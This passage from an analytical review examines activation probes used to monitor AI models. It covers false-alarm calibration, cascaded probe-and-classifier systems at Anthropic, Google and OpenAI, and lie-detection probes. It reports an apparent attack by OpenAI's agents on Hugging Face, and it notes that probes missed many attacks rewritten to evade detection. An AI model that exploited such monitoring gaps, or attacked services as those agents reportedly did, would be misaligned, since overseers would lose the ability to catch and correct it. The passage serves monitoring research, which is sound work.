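| Harmless calibration cases | Cases above the threshold | True false-alarm rate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

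The bootstrap is unreliable in the first row because no resample can contain a score above the highest one observed. The only real remedy is more calibration data.

Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data, rather than by fixing a false-alarm rate. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and the team wanted almost no ordinary users to trigger the monitor.

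### Probes in deployed systems

Developers often use probes as the first stage of a larger system. In the example with 1,089 alarms, suppose a second classifier checks every alarm, again with 90% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate. If its errors are independent of the probe's, it keeps 81 of the 90 real alarms and 10 of the 999 false ones. Then 89% of the remaining alarms are real, but the system catches 81% of bad cases instead of 90%.

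*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, which Anthropic built to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a fine-tuned language model, which contributes to the final score. During a month of testing on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. So fewer than 1 in 100 of the escalated exchanges were flagged for refusal, which is acceptable because a false alarm from the probe only uses some extra computation.

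The independence assumption is optimistic, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores correlated with each other. This may be why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the 0.05% refusal rate as a share of harmless queries, but the paper gives it as a share of all production traffic. Some of the refused exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate could be lower. The traffic figures don't show how many attacks the system missed. To test for misses, Anthropic had people try to break the system, and they found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

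Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment of probes in Gemini. In their tests, sending about 8% of cases to a language model gave a lower error than the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Their selected probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection.

OpenAI described its monitoring system in October 2026, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Activation probes screen traffic first, and OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that means more false alarms. Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to the next stage because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from its coding agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to a language-model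 reviewer, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*.

Random sampling lets reviewers estimate how many bad cases the probes miss. If they find three in a random 5% of the unflagged traffic, there are probably about 3 / 0.05 = 60 in all of it. This assumes that the reviewers recognise every bad case they see, and with only three cases the estimate is very uncertain.

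These are the companies' own accounts. None includes a test of whether the probe direction causes the behaviour, but this purpose doesn't require one. An outsider would want an independent measurement of detection and false alarms on current traffic, repeated whenever the model changes.

### What evidence each use requires

| Use | Evidence needed | Is an intervention on the activations needed? |
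|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detection and false-alarm rates at the chosen threshold, with intervals, on realistic and recent traffic | No |
| Triage for human review | Share of real cases among those that reviewers have time to read, compared with random selection and a text classifier | No |
| Explaining a behaviour | Effects of changing the probed direction within its normal range, compared with controls | Yes |
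| Steering or editing a behaviour | Effects of the exact edit on the target behaviour and on other abilities | Yes |
| Claiming that a model "knows" something | Tests that separate the fact from its correlates, and behaviour that depends on the fact across different questions | Yes, if the claim is that the probed representation is what the model uses |

The standard is much lower for triage than for automatic blocking. If 8% of alarms are real, blocking every flagged exchange would stop 999 harmless exchanges along with 90 bad ones. But a reviewer who reads 100 flagged exchanges would find about eight bad ones, while 100 exchanges chosen at random would contain 0.1 on average.

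When a probe is used to edit activations, its accuracy matters less than the edit's effect. *Legible Failures* edited the activations only when the probe's answer differed from the model's, and this raised accuracy on all eight models tested. This result is good evidence for using the edit on similar tasks, whether or not the model normally relies on the edited direction.

A probe's results are easiest to overstate when describing what a model "knows". Goodfire uses the word in a title, and Anthropic compares its probe's signals to Claude's "gut intuitions". A high score is not enough to establish what either phrase suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, the probes detected false claims from the activations of one model as it processed transcripts written by another, so they can't show what the model that made the claims knew.

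A lie-detector probe may predict well because it tracks what the user expects to hear rather than the truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tests this explanation with data in which the two differ. Many lie-detector probes failed to generalise to that data. Such probes may still be useful where truth and expectation match, but their scores are poor evidence of what a model believes.

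A model's behaviour can support a modest claim about its knowledge without any probe. *Did you lie?* kept only examples in which the model correctly answered a neutrally worded version of the question, then checked whether it answered falsely under other conditions. The model knew the answer in the sense that it could give it when asked neutrally.
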